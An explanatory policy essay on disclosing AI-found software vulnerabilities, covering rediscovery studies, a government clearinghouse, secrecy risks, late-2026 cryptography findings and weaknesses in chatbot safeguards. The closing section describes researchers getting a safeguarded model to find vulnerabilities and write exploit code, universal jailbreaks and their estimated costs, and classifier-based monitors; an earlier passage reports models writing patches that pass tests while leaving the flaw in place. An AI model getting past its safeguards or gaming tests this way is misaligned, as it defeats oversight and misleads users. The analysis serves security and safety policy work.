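Experiments give a mixed picture of how often that happens. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 vulnerabilities. The best model found 65 of them in four passes over the code, and all ten models combined found 84 in forty passes. Three cheap models found 70 in a total of twelve passes, which cost $66. However, AI had discovered all 95 before the test, so they were probably easier for AI to find than most vulnerabilities.

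David and Gervais (2026) found a much lower rate in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They chose six bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos model and gave three other models the right file to search. Each model had three attempts at each bug. Only six of the 54 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 found a missing length check in the FreeBSD operating system every time, but four of the six bugs were never found by a model assigned to look for them. The models often settled on other suspicious-looking code in the file and missed the real flaw.

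This experiment probably understates what attackers could do by the end of 2026. Each stage of an attempt had at most 15 minutes, and newer models have come out since. The model the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7 also had an identifier from May 2025, so it may have been older than its name suggests.

The best evidence against frequent rediscovery comes from the scan that Mitchell describes. Echo, a security vendor, gave the same code to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Removing repeats and false alarms left 121 potential issues. Only one appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two models' results, and the other 100 appeared in just one model's results.

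These figures understate the risk that somebody who already has a finding faces from others finding the same issue. The three models made 143 finds, counting an issue once for each model that found it. For 43 of those finds, or 30%, at least one of the other two models had found the same issue. That is a substantial overlap for one hunt with each model. An attacker can run more hunts, and the one with GLM-5.3 cost about $22.

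Finding a flaw also takes less skill than it used to. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. If ten people searched independently and each had a 5% chance of finding a given flaw in a month, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 40%.

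The claim that somebody else will *probably* find a flaw soon is therefore plausible for bugs that public models find easily, but nobody has shown it for a typical finding. The studies also count any second finder, though only a hostile one endangers users. A company could check whether others are likely to find a bug by running a few cheap public models over the same code. If the models find it, the company should assume that attackers can too.

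### What a shared programme adds to a private report

The clearest gain from pooling is reaching every affected product. A private email reaches the volunteers, but a coordinator can also contact the phone maker and the hospital's supplier while the patch is being prepared. After the patch comes out, a CVE record gives everyone else a name to search for. Cybersecurity Dive also mentions that when users write their own patches for old, unsupported versions, a clearinghouse could tell other users about them. A maintainer who has moved on to newer versions may have no reason to do that.

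Removing duplicate reports may add little. A duplicate occurs when another honest finder rediscovers a flaw, so if rediscovery is rare, there are few duplicates to remove. If it is common, a clearinghouse can save maintainers time only when finders go to it first. If a company writes to the volunteer maintainers on the day it files its report with the clearinghouse, which is safer, they still have another report to read.

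Much of the noise also comes from individual finders. Echo's models produced 446 findings, and 121 remained after Echo removed repeated reports, unreachable code, documented behaviour and false positives. Katie Moussouris thought that a clearinghouse that filtered reports well could "convert AI noise into defensive signal", but a company can filter its own findings before it contacts anybody.

The case for central ranking is stronger. A maintainer can rank their own bugs but can't compare them with bugs in other projects, and finders' ratings are unreliable. In the Echo study that Mitchell describes, models rated one issue anywhere from critical to not a vulnerability, and testing showed it was low severity. The models rated 45% of all findings high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after validation.

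A central office would have to test the flaws to do any better, given the National Vulnerability Database's poor record on severity scores.

Public statistics wouldn't protect the hospital this month, but they could eventually show which kinds of bug are becoming common and which vendors take longest to fix them. Pooled reports from several companies could also settle the dispute about rediscovery by showing how often two companies find the same flaw, which no company can work out from its own records alone.

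The last possible gain is pressure on slow vendors. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, analysed records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They found that publishing a flaw made a vendor that hadn't yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, though this doesn't mean that patches arrived two and a half times as fast.

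But a company can get much of this effect alone by setting a deadline and keeping to it. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, which suggests that a respected coordinator may add further pressure. CERT/CC may have handled different kinds of flaws, though, so its reputation may not explain the whole difference.

Deadline pressure also speeds up patching only when the people doing it can work faster. That study's vendor data predates the surge in AI reports, and a volunteer who already spends every free evening on patches can't hire someone to meet a deadline.

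### Whether sharing helps attackers more

Sharing a flaw can help attackers even if the finder never publishes the details. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a developer who had heard a rumour about a security issue. Madhavapeddy's AI agents found a way to exploit it "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch was available. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy argued that this makes traditional embargoes in open source less effective.

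If even a rumour of a flaw is dangerous, every extra person who knows about it adds to the danger. Suppose that each recipient of an early warning has a 1% chance of accidentally revealing something before the patch is ready. The chance of a leak is then about 5% with five recipients and about 26% with thirty. The PHP embargo failed when two CVE numbers leaked, and *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reported a surge in attempted attacks as details became known.

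Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can use AI to build an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. Most users take far longer to install an update.

Mandiant, Google's security firm, tracks this race with a measure called time to exploit. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes it as the average time attackers take to exploit a vulnerability, before or after the vendor releases a patch. If attackers exploited one flaw 20 days before its patch and another six days after, the average would be −7 days.

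The average time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation was 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and five days in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024. Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* reports an estimated −7 days for 2025.

The average covers only flaws that attackers have exploited, and most flaws are never exploited, so it does not mean that attackers exploit a typical flaw a week before its patch. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Vendors and researchers disclosed more than 10,000 in each of July and August, so attackers exploited well under 1%. The −7 figure also describes 2025, before the most capable bug-finding models came out, and Mandiant did not think AI had directly caused that year's breaches.

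The negative average is a poor argument against sharing. If attackers are already using a flaw before a patch exists, secrecy mostly keeps victims from finding out. An early warning could at least let them disconnect the vulnerable system or monitor it more closely.

Google's findings for 2026 are more worrying for anyone who publishes patches. According to Greig, the analysts attributed the increase in exploitation to fast attacks with high-risk exploits, not to a surge in new zero-days. They thought attackers might find it easier to use AI to study patches and announcements than to search for unknown flaws.

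But a private report also leads to a patch, and for open-source software that patch is public. Attackers can study it whether or not the finder told a clearinghouse or asked for a CVE number. If the volunteers fix the image bug without announcing it, an attacker with an AI model may still notice the changed lines, while the hospital has no reason to install the update quickly. Once a patch is public, a CVE record probably helps defenders more than attackers.

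Pooling adds danger earlier, when a clearinghouse, a dozen vendors and perhaps several government agencies know about an unfixed flaw. Staged release, as in OpenAI's five-stage plan, is meant to limit this danger by telling more people only after the maintainers have tested a fix.

Testing the fix matters because a bad patch shows attackers where a flaw is without closing it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. A clearinghouse that rushed out AI-written patches could leave users less safe.

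Staged release for PHP took several companies two months of work, and nobody can do that for thousands of flaws. For most of them, the practical version is to report the flaw privately to the maintainer, involve a coordinator only if several vendors need time to prepare, and publish a CVE record on the day of the patch.

Stanley's idea of giving up embargoes would go too far, even if rediscovery is common. If 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a month, four out of five would still have no second finder after 30 days. Publishing all five on the first day would reveal those four to attackers. An immediate warning makes more sense when attackers are already using the flaw or when users can protect themselves without a patch.

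In 2005, Eric Rescorla raised a more general doubt in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, questioning whether looking for vulnerabilities was worthwhile at all. If software contains a vast number of flaws, removing one hardly reduces an attacker's choices, while releasing a patch exposes everyone who is slow to update. Similarly, according to Ablon's slides, low rediscovery may mean that flaws are plentiful, in which case disclosing one gives only modest protection.

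This objection applies to private reports too, so it isn't a reason to prefer them over pooling. It does suggest that a programme should concentrate on flaws that attackers are likely to find and use soon, such as those that public models find on every pass.

### What "tolerable cost" would have to mean

A company that already reports flaws privately has to validate them and write them up anyway, so only the drawbacks that pooling adds count against it. These include the staff time spent dealing with the programme, the risk that someone steals the flaws from a central store, and anything the reports reveal to competitors or a court about the company's safeguards or methods.

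Somebody defending the argument would have to show, for each kind of finding, that these drawbacks are small compared with the harm that pooling prevents. A drawback that is tolerable for one bug in an image library might not be tolerable for a detailed account of how to get round a model's safeguards. Counting only the drawbacks for the company would also be misleading if the programme creates more work for volunteers.

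### Which findings the argument covers

The argument is strongest for a confirmed vulnerability in open-source code that many products reuse, because public models may well find the flaw too and the maintainers can't reach everyone who has to update. The finder should write to the maintainers at once and bring in a coordinator if several vendors need to act together. When the patch comes out, the flaw should have a CVE record.

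When a flaw affects one vendor's product, a private report to the vendor is usually most of what is needed before the fix, because the vendor knows the product and can often contact its customers. A clearinghouse becomes useful if the vendor doesn't answer or if the same mistake turns up elsewhere. Customers who have to install the update still need a public record.

When the flaw is in the company's own software, there is no outside maintainer to tell. Sharing it before it is fixed would usually add risk without helping anyone. After the fix, if users have to update their own copies, the case for a CVE record is as strong as for anyone else's software.

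The argument hardly applies to a bug the company has already fixed on its own servers, because users have nothing to install. It doesn't apply at all to bugs in code that has never reached a user.

The argument for pooling applies only partly to flaws in the models themselves. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models clearly concerns others, and somebody else may find it. But the programmes built for software can't distribute a patch for it, and a full description may give attackers instructions they can use for as long as the models remain vulnerable. Telling the other developers privately would bring most of the benefit. If a flaw affects only one company's model, there may be nobody else to tell except businesses that build on that model.

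Developers should not pool findings that no human or reliable test has confirmed, unless a maintainer has asked for them. Sending Anthropic's roughly 31,600 unreviewed candidates to Gold Eagle would mostly move the work of checking them to an office with fewer analysts.

The case is different for bugs that Anthropic has confirmed but not reported. The company says it lacks the capacity to tell the maintainers about them, so for now the maintainers won't be told unless the bugs are pooled. A coordinator with spare staff could take some of these bugs and contact the maintainers. If no coordinator has spare staff, Anthropic would do more good by paying for people to send the reports.

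## Whether a central, government-run store can be trusted with unfixed flaws

Anyone who sends an unfixed flaw to a clearinghouse has to trust whoever keeps the report. A thief could steal it, or the government could use the flaw to spy on somebody. Shayne Higdon, chief executive of the security firm Wallarm, raised both possibilities in June, after President Trump ordered the clearinghouse. He called a government stockpile of unpatched flaws "a double-edged sword", because it would be a valuable target and it was unclear how officials would handle the flaws before they were fixed (Tarre, 2026, *White House AI order draws fresh cybersecurity scrutiny*). Better security would help against thieves, but it wouldn't stop an agency that is entitled to read the reports from using the flaws to spy.

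### If somebody steals the reports

Gold Eagle makes VINCE the main repository for nationally important flaws, and Cybersecurity Dive expects criminals and hostile governments to try hard to break into it. Katie Moussouris told the outlet that unpatched vulnerabilities gathered in one place are "a juicy target for adversaries". Without a central store, a spy who wanted flaws in a thousand products would have to break into a thousand projects and companies.

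Secret stores of flaws have leaked before. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had taken over a privileged account and read private bug reports describing 53 severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of them by then, but the intruder used at least one of the other ten to attack Firefox users. Governments have lost flaws too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers traced to the NSA. Microsoft had patched the flaw that one of these tools exploited a month before the tool was published, but many users still had not installed the patch when WannaCry, a malicious program built on that tool, disrupted British hospitals.

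A clearinghouse adds to the risk because finders keep their own copies. Suppose five companies each hold 1,000 different unfixed flaws and each has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. Thieves would take an average of 100 flaws a year. If the companies also send copies to a clearinghouse with the same 2% chance, the average rises to almost 200. Thieves would also have a 2% chance each year of taking all 5,000 at once, which was practically impossible before. On Moussouris's reasoning, the clearinghouse's risk would be higher than 2%, because attackers would put more effort into stealing a larger collection. The clearinghouse may well be better defended than the volunteers' email, but the volunteers need the report anyway, so the risk from their email remains.

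A central store would be less dangerous if it held less detail. A coordinator has to know which product is affected to contact the right vendors, but the finder could send the working exploit only to the maintainer. This would make a stolen report less useful to an attacker, though perhaps not by much, since Madhavapeddy's AI agents built an attack from little more than a rumour. CERT/CC also needs enough evidence to verify a report, and software that removes duplicates needs each bug's rough location.

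Deleting reports once the flaws are fixed would stop an archive from building up, which would protect people who are slow to update, but it would not reduce the number of unfixed flaws in the store, which are the ones a thief wants most. That number is roughly the number of flaws received each month multiplied by the number of months each takes to fix. If a store receives 1,000 flaws a month and each takes four months to fix, it will hold about 4,000 unfixed flaws at any time.

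Split custody offers more protection. The clearinghouse could encrypt each report and divide the key among the finder, CERT/CC and an open-source foundation, so that opening the report would take any two of them. Someone who broke into one of the three would get unreadable data. But Gold Eagle's software is supposed to read, compare and rank every report. If it can decrypt everything automatically, an intruder who takes control of it can too.

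The government does not appear to have announced any of these protections for Gold Eagle. When the White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, it described speed, scale and the agencies involved, but did not mention limiting detail, deleting reports or splitting custody. Two weeks later, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained what confidentiality protections would apply to submissions. A company can limit its exposure by withholding the exploit, but it can't decide how long VINCE keeps the rest of the report.

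The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group at Georgia Tech, would prefer AI companies to give powerful models directly to defenders, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, instead of having flaws collected centrally. Organisations could then find and fix flaws in their own code, and few unfixed flaws would have to leave the organisation. The group also cites a federal system, Automated Indicator Sharing, as a poor precedent. The system circulates signs of attacks, such as malicious addresses. Participation fell 65% from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 non-federal members by 2024, and one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection.

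Those figures are evidence that a government channel can fail to be useful. They are weaker evidence that companies feared theft or misuse, because they concern signs of attacks, which are much less sensitive than unfixed flaws. The group's alternative also works best for organisations with security staff. If the two volunteers scanned their own image library and found a serious bug, someone would still have to warn the phone maker and the hospital's supplier.

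### What the US government may keep secret

An intelligence agency can use an unfixed flaw to get into a target's phone or network, but it loses that access if the vendor fixes the flaw. The US government weighs these interests, or "equities", in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current charter for that process in November 2017.

An agency that learns of a newly discovered flaw that isn't publicly known is supposed to submit it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA acts as secretariat and passes the submission to the other members. Those with a stake in the flaw try to agree on what to do. If they can't, an Equities Review Board of ten departments and agencies votes, and a member that objects can take the matter to the National Security Council. Officials aim to tell the vendor within seven business days of a decision to disclose.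 Each year, the board reconsiders any flaw that was kept secret.

The charter has four groups of criteria. The defensive criteria are how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the vendor can fix it and users will install the fix. The board weighs these against the flaw's value to spies, police and the military, including whether they have another way to reach the same target. The last two groups cover the harm to relations with companies and with other countries if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

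If AI makes rediscovery more common, the board should lean further towards disclosure. Keeping a flaw is much riskier when a cheap public model can find it than when a rival has a 1% chance of finding it before the next annual review. The charter rightly has the board consider how likely rediscovery is, but outsiders can't tell what the board concludes.

The normal process also has exceptions for sensitive operations and agreements with outside partners, and the annex that sets out these categories is classified. A purchase can also keep a flaw out of the process. In 2016 the FBI bought a tool to unlock an attacker's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

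Little about the results is public. According to an unclassified report, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, including ten that agencies had kept secret after an earlier review. The report did not give the number still secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the share disclosed. The privacy and security researcher Soghoian argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the process favours secrecy and that people outside the intelligence agencies should have more say.

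### Would that process cover a company's report?

The charter counts a flaw as publicly known once the vendor knows about it, even if nobody else does. If an AI company reports a flaw to the image library's volunteers and to Gold Eagle on the same day, the board has nothing to decide, because the government can't keep the flaw from volunteers who already know about it. The charter also excludes flaws that come from security researchers and are meant for rapid disclosure, as most reports to CERT/CC are.

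This protects the volunteers from a government decision to withhold the flaw from them, but because the flaw is outside the process, nobody reviews what agencies do with it before it is patched. If the volunteers take 40 days to patch it, an agency with access to the report could exploit the flaw for those 40 days, and for longer against anyone who updates late. No public evidence shows that a US agency has done this with a report to VINCE, but an agency that had would be unlikely to disclose it.

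The risk is greater if the company tells only the clearinghouse, as Anthropic might with the confirmed flaws it hasn't yet reported to maintainers. Until a coordinator told the maintainers, an agency that had seen the reports could treat the flaws as newly discovered and unknown to the vendor. The board could then, in principle, vote to keep them secret. A company can avoid this by first sending each maintainer a notice, even a short one. It could also submit flaws under written terms that they be used only for repair, though the government would have to accept those terms.

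Whether the clearinghouse can be trusted depends largely on whether the NSA can read the reports. The executive order instructs the Treasury to form the clearinghouse with several officials, including the Secretary of War "through the Director of the National Security Agency" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the Department of War, to which the NSA belongs, as one of three bodies that manage the clearinghouse. These descriptions suggest that the NSA's role goes beyond occasional advice, but they don't establish whether it can read the reports.

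The NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers could help rank the flaws. Gold Eagle's official purpose is defensive, and at the launch Secretary of War Pete Hegseth promised to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities". But the NSA could benefit from the reports without exploiting any of them. By comparing them with the flaws it keeps secret, it would learn which of its tools were about to stop working and could switch to others in time.

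A published rule could remove much of this doubt by barring offensive units from reading submissions before a fix is public and requiring an inspector general to check the access logs. Federal law already limits what agencies may do with some shared information, but a company deciding where to send a flaw would want to know how those limits apply to VINCE.

### China's 48-hour rule

Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government, which Gold Eagle only invites them to do. Since September 2021, the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities have required vendors to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. Each report must name the product and affected versions and describe the flaw and its likely impact. Few vendors can finish a patch in that time, so the ministry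 regularly receives reports of unfixed flaws. The rules also forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the vendor.

In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso used public documents to trace where the ministry sends these reports. The ministry passes them to China's national emergency response team, whose partners include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that runs hacking operations. Microsoft had already written in its *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 that hackers based in China were using more flaws that were previously unknown, and that this probably reflected the rule's first full year.

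Neither source links a specific attack to a specific report. Cary and Del Rosso established that an intelligence body can get the reports, but not that it exploits them. The increase Microsoft reported came soon after the rule, but hackers may simply have improved, or defenders may have noticed more of their attacks. When investigators find attackers using an unknown flaw, they usually can't tell whether the attackers got it from a vendor's report, discovered it themselves or bought it.

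An older database gives somewhat more direct evidence of interference. The security firm Recorded Future found in 2017 that a public vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security was slower to publish flaws that attackers could use. The ministry later changed the publication dates of at least 267 entries, which made the delays harder to see. This looks like an intelligence service reviewing flaws before publishing them, but the delays were found four years before the 48-hour rule and in a different database.

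An important difference is that Gold Eagle is voluntary, so a company that distrusts it can stay away. However, American companies may feel some pressure to cooperate. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines and occasionally slows unreleased models, which VandeHei compares to "a secret regulatory regime". A company waiting for the NSA to approve its next model might hesitate to refuse if the agency also asked for the flaws it has found.

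### When one government hears first

A hospital in Lyon is as likely to use the image library as one in Chicago. If an American company tells the US government about the bug before it tells the volunteers, the French hospital depends for a while on the goodwill of a foreign government that may have reasons to spy in France. Officials in France, India or Brazil could reasonably demand the same early notice. If twenty governments each received the report before the bug was patched, any of them could exploit the bug or have the report stolen.

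Such a demand can conflict with coordinated disclosure, as it did in China. In November 2021 an engineer at the technology company Alibaba followed normal practice by reporting a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software, to its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation. China's industry ministry then suspended a cooperation arrangement with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

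For ordinary software, telling the maintainers first treats every country alike, because their patch is available to everyone at the same time. Companies can involve governments later if those governments have something to contribute, as in OpenAI's plan after the PHP flaws, and can brief several of them together. This order is much harder to follow when there is no maintainer to tell.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

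Much of the internet uses encryption that relies on mathematical problems nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of that mathematics while testing unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that, according to the New York Times's unnamed sources, Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography, a very common method, in October 2026 and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November.

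Fixing such a weakness means moving browsers, servers, payment systems and everything they connect to onto different algorithms, and both ends of a connection have to support the new one. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, are designed to resist future quantum computers. Britain's official timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to switch. Spies can also record encrypted traffic today and read it once they have a working attack, so switching doesn't protect messages they have already recorded. A 90-day disclosure deadline would therefore expose users long before most of them could be safe.

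VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, about the discoveries, and that private talks had been under way since the summer. The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

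Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards, and many people assumed that the warning was about those papers. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered the published work no threat to the new standards. The next day the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the unpublished discovery was real, new and about algorithms already in use, and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as the papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that the British had learned of the discovery from their American partner through classified channels. When asked who had found it and why the details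 were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA.

#### The request to pause

The NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Separately, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff in mid-November not to use the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". VandeHei's sources confirmed the pause request but couldn't say whether every company had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026)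 reports that the agency disputed these accounts on 8 December.

The two companies announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had been in "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

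The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that finders should be careful about when and how they disclose a dangerous result, but that governments shouldn't slow the research. People trust a cryptographic method because experts have spent years trying and failing to break it. If American laboratories stop trying, researchers elsewhere can still find the same mathematics. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers without such an interest would agree with her.

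That argument is persuasive against a long or general pause, because the two companies seem to have found the weaknesses within weeks of each other, which suggests that a third laboratory could find them too. The argument is less persuasive against a short pause. If American laboratories are a few months ahead, every new result is something a foreign spy could steal before anyone has replaced the old algorithms. Tight security would reduce that danger without stopping the research, but only if the companies can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

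#### What the secrecy did

In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) called the disclosure "messy and confusing" because neither the government nor the companies would name the affected standards, which left people guessing. Soghoian describes how the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that there was an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA, another common method, was affected too. However, Faisal notes that the Financial Times's sources said the findings did not compromise the usual 2048-bit form of RSA.

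Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had heard that a popular curve called P-256 was "broken", but cryptographers use that word for any attack that is clearly faster than the best one known before. The standard attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, which would take roughly 11 trillion years on a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second. An attack that took 2^100 steps would count as breaking the curve, but it would still take the same machine about 40,000 years. Nobody has published the real figure, so readers can't tell whether the weakness is closer to this example or to an attack that a government could carry out.

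As the first recipient, the US government did things that no maintainer could have done. It pressed the operators of its most sensitive networks to move faster, and eight large technology companies endorsed its guidance. It also told at least one ally. But it gave ordinary users and most of the world's engineers very little usable information. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, published a short statement that named no algorithms. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

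The NSA also had a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes, so a weakness in widely used encryption is both a danger and an opportunity for it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. He also thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If he is right, no board had to consider whether to disclose these weaknesses.

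The companies in this case went to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it is not a test of Gold Eagle. But it shows that a government can ask for more than the finding. The NSA reportedly also wanted influence over what the companies would study next, and it shared control over what they told the public.

Anthropic handled its lattice results differently, showing them in advance to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). The panel could then publish its own assessment, so people didn't have to rely on the word of a government or the finder. A similar panel with members from several countries could have reviewed the unpublished weaknesses under an embargo and told the public which algorithms to replace first, without explaining the attack. Even naming the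 algorithms would have helped rival researchers know where to look, though Valsorda's analysis suggests they could already make a good guess.

It remains unclear which governments besides Britain's have received the details, whether the laboratories agreed to any pause, and whether the NSA may use the weaknesses while everyone else replaces the affected encryption.

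## Flaws in a developer's own safeguards

Only the developer can repair a weakness in its chatbot's safeguards, whereas the cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026 had no single owner who could repair them. When the developer's own staff find the weakness, the developer already knows about it, and the remaining question is whether it should tell anyone else.

### How the layers work, and how companies repair them

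Developers usually stack several safeguards, so that if a harmful request gets past one, another may still stop it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations as they happen, and later checking for abuse, which can lead to a ban. OpenAI also makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky. When the model works as an agent, another system reads its reasoning and actions and steps in if it detects serious misbehaviour.

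Many of these monitors are classifiers, smaller AI systems that filter a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attacks but also frustrates more programmers by blocking harmless requests.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, a version of the same model reserved for trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite these safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the matter with US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. On 12 June the US government placed export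 controls on both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers didn't have to install anything, but they noticed the change because the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. In August the company adjusted another layer in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company now switches users who ask about biology to a weaker model about 85% less often.

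A software patch can remove a bug completely, but a new classifier only makes a jailbreak harder. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined. However, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took its experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. Developers therefore try to make jailbreaks hard to find and useful for only a few tasks.

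A complete description of a jailbreak is more dangerous than a description of most bugs, because a reader may be able to use the jailbreak immediately, without first building an exploit.

### The company's case for secrecy

These differences give a company a reasonable argument for keeping flaws in its safeguards private. An account of a flaw shows attackers how the safeguards work, which makes them easier to beat. Hardly anyone outside the company can put the account to good use, because only the company can change its filters. If this is right, disclosure adds risk without protecting anyone. OpenAI relies partly on this reasoning when it publishes only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report and withholds details that might help attackers.

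Whether an account of a flaw gives away the safeguards' design depends on how much detail it includes. In its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. Readers learn that the safeguards failed and how badly, but not how to make them fail again. Naming the layer that failed is riskier before the flaw is fixed, because an attacker could concentrate on that layer.

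The claim that a secret design is harder to beat is partly true. An encryption method can be published without weakening it because its protection comes from a secret key, but a filter has no such key. Anyone who could build a close copy of the filter could try thousands of attacks on it without being noticed by account monitoring. Inside knowledge also helps friendly testers. OpenAI has had the AI Security Institute test its safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, access to non-public tools and design details made the testing more thorough than public material alone would have allowed. The institute submitted more than a dozen reports, some of which led to fixes. Attackers would presumably benefit from the same details.

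But attackers can also learn a great deal by testing attacks on the public product. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four companies' models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested would cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone would cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

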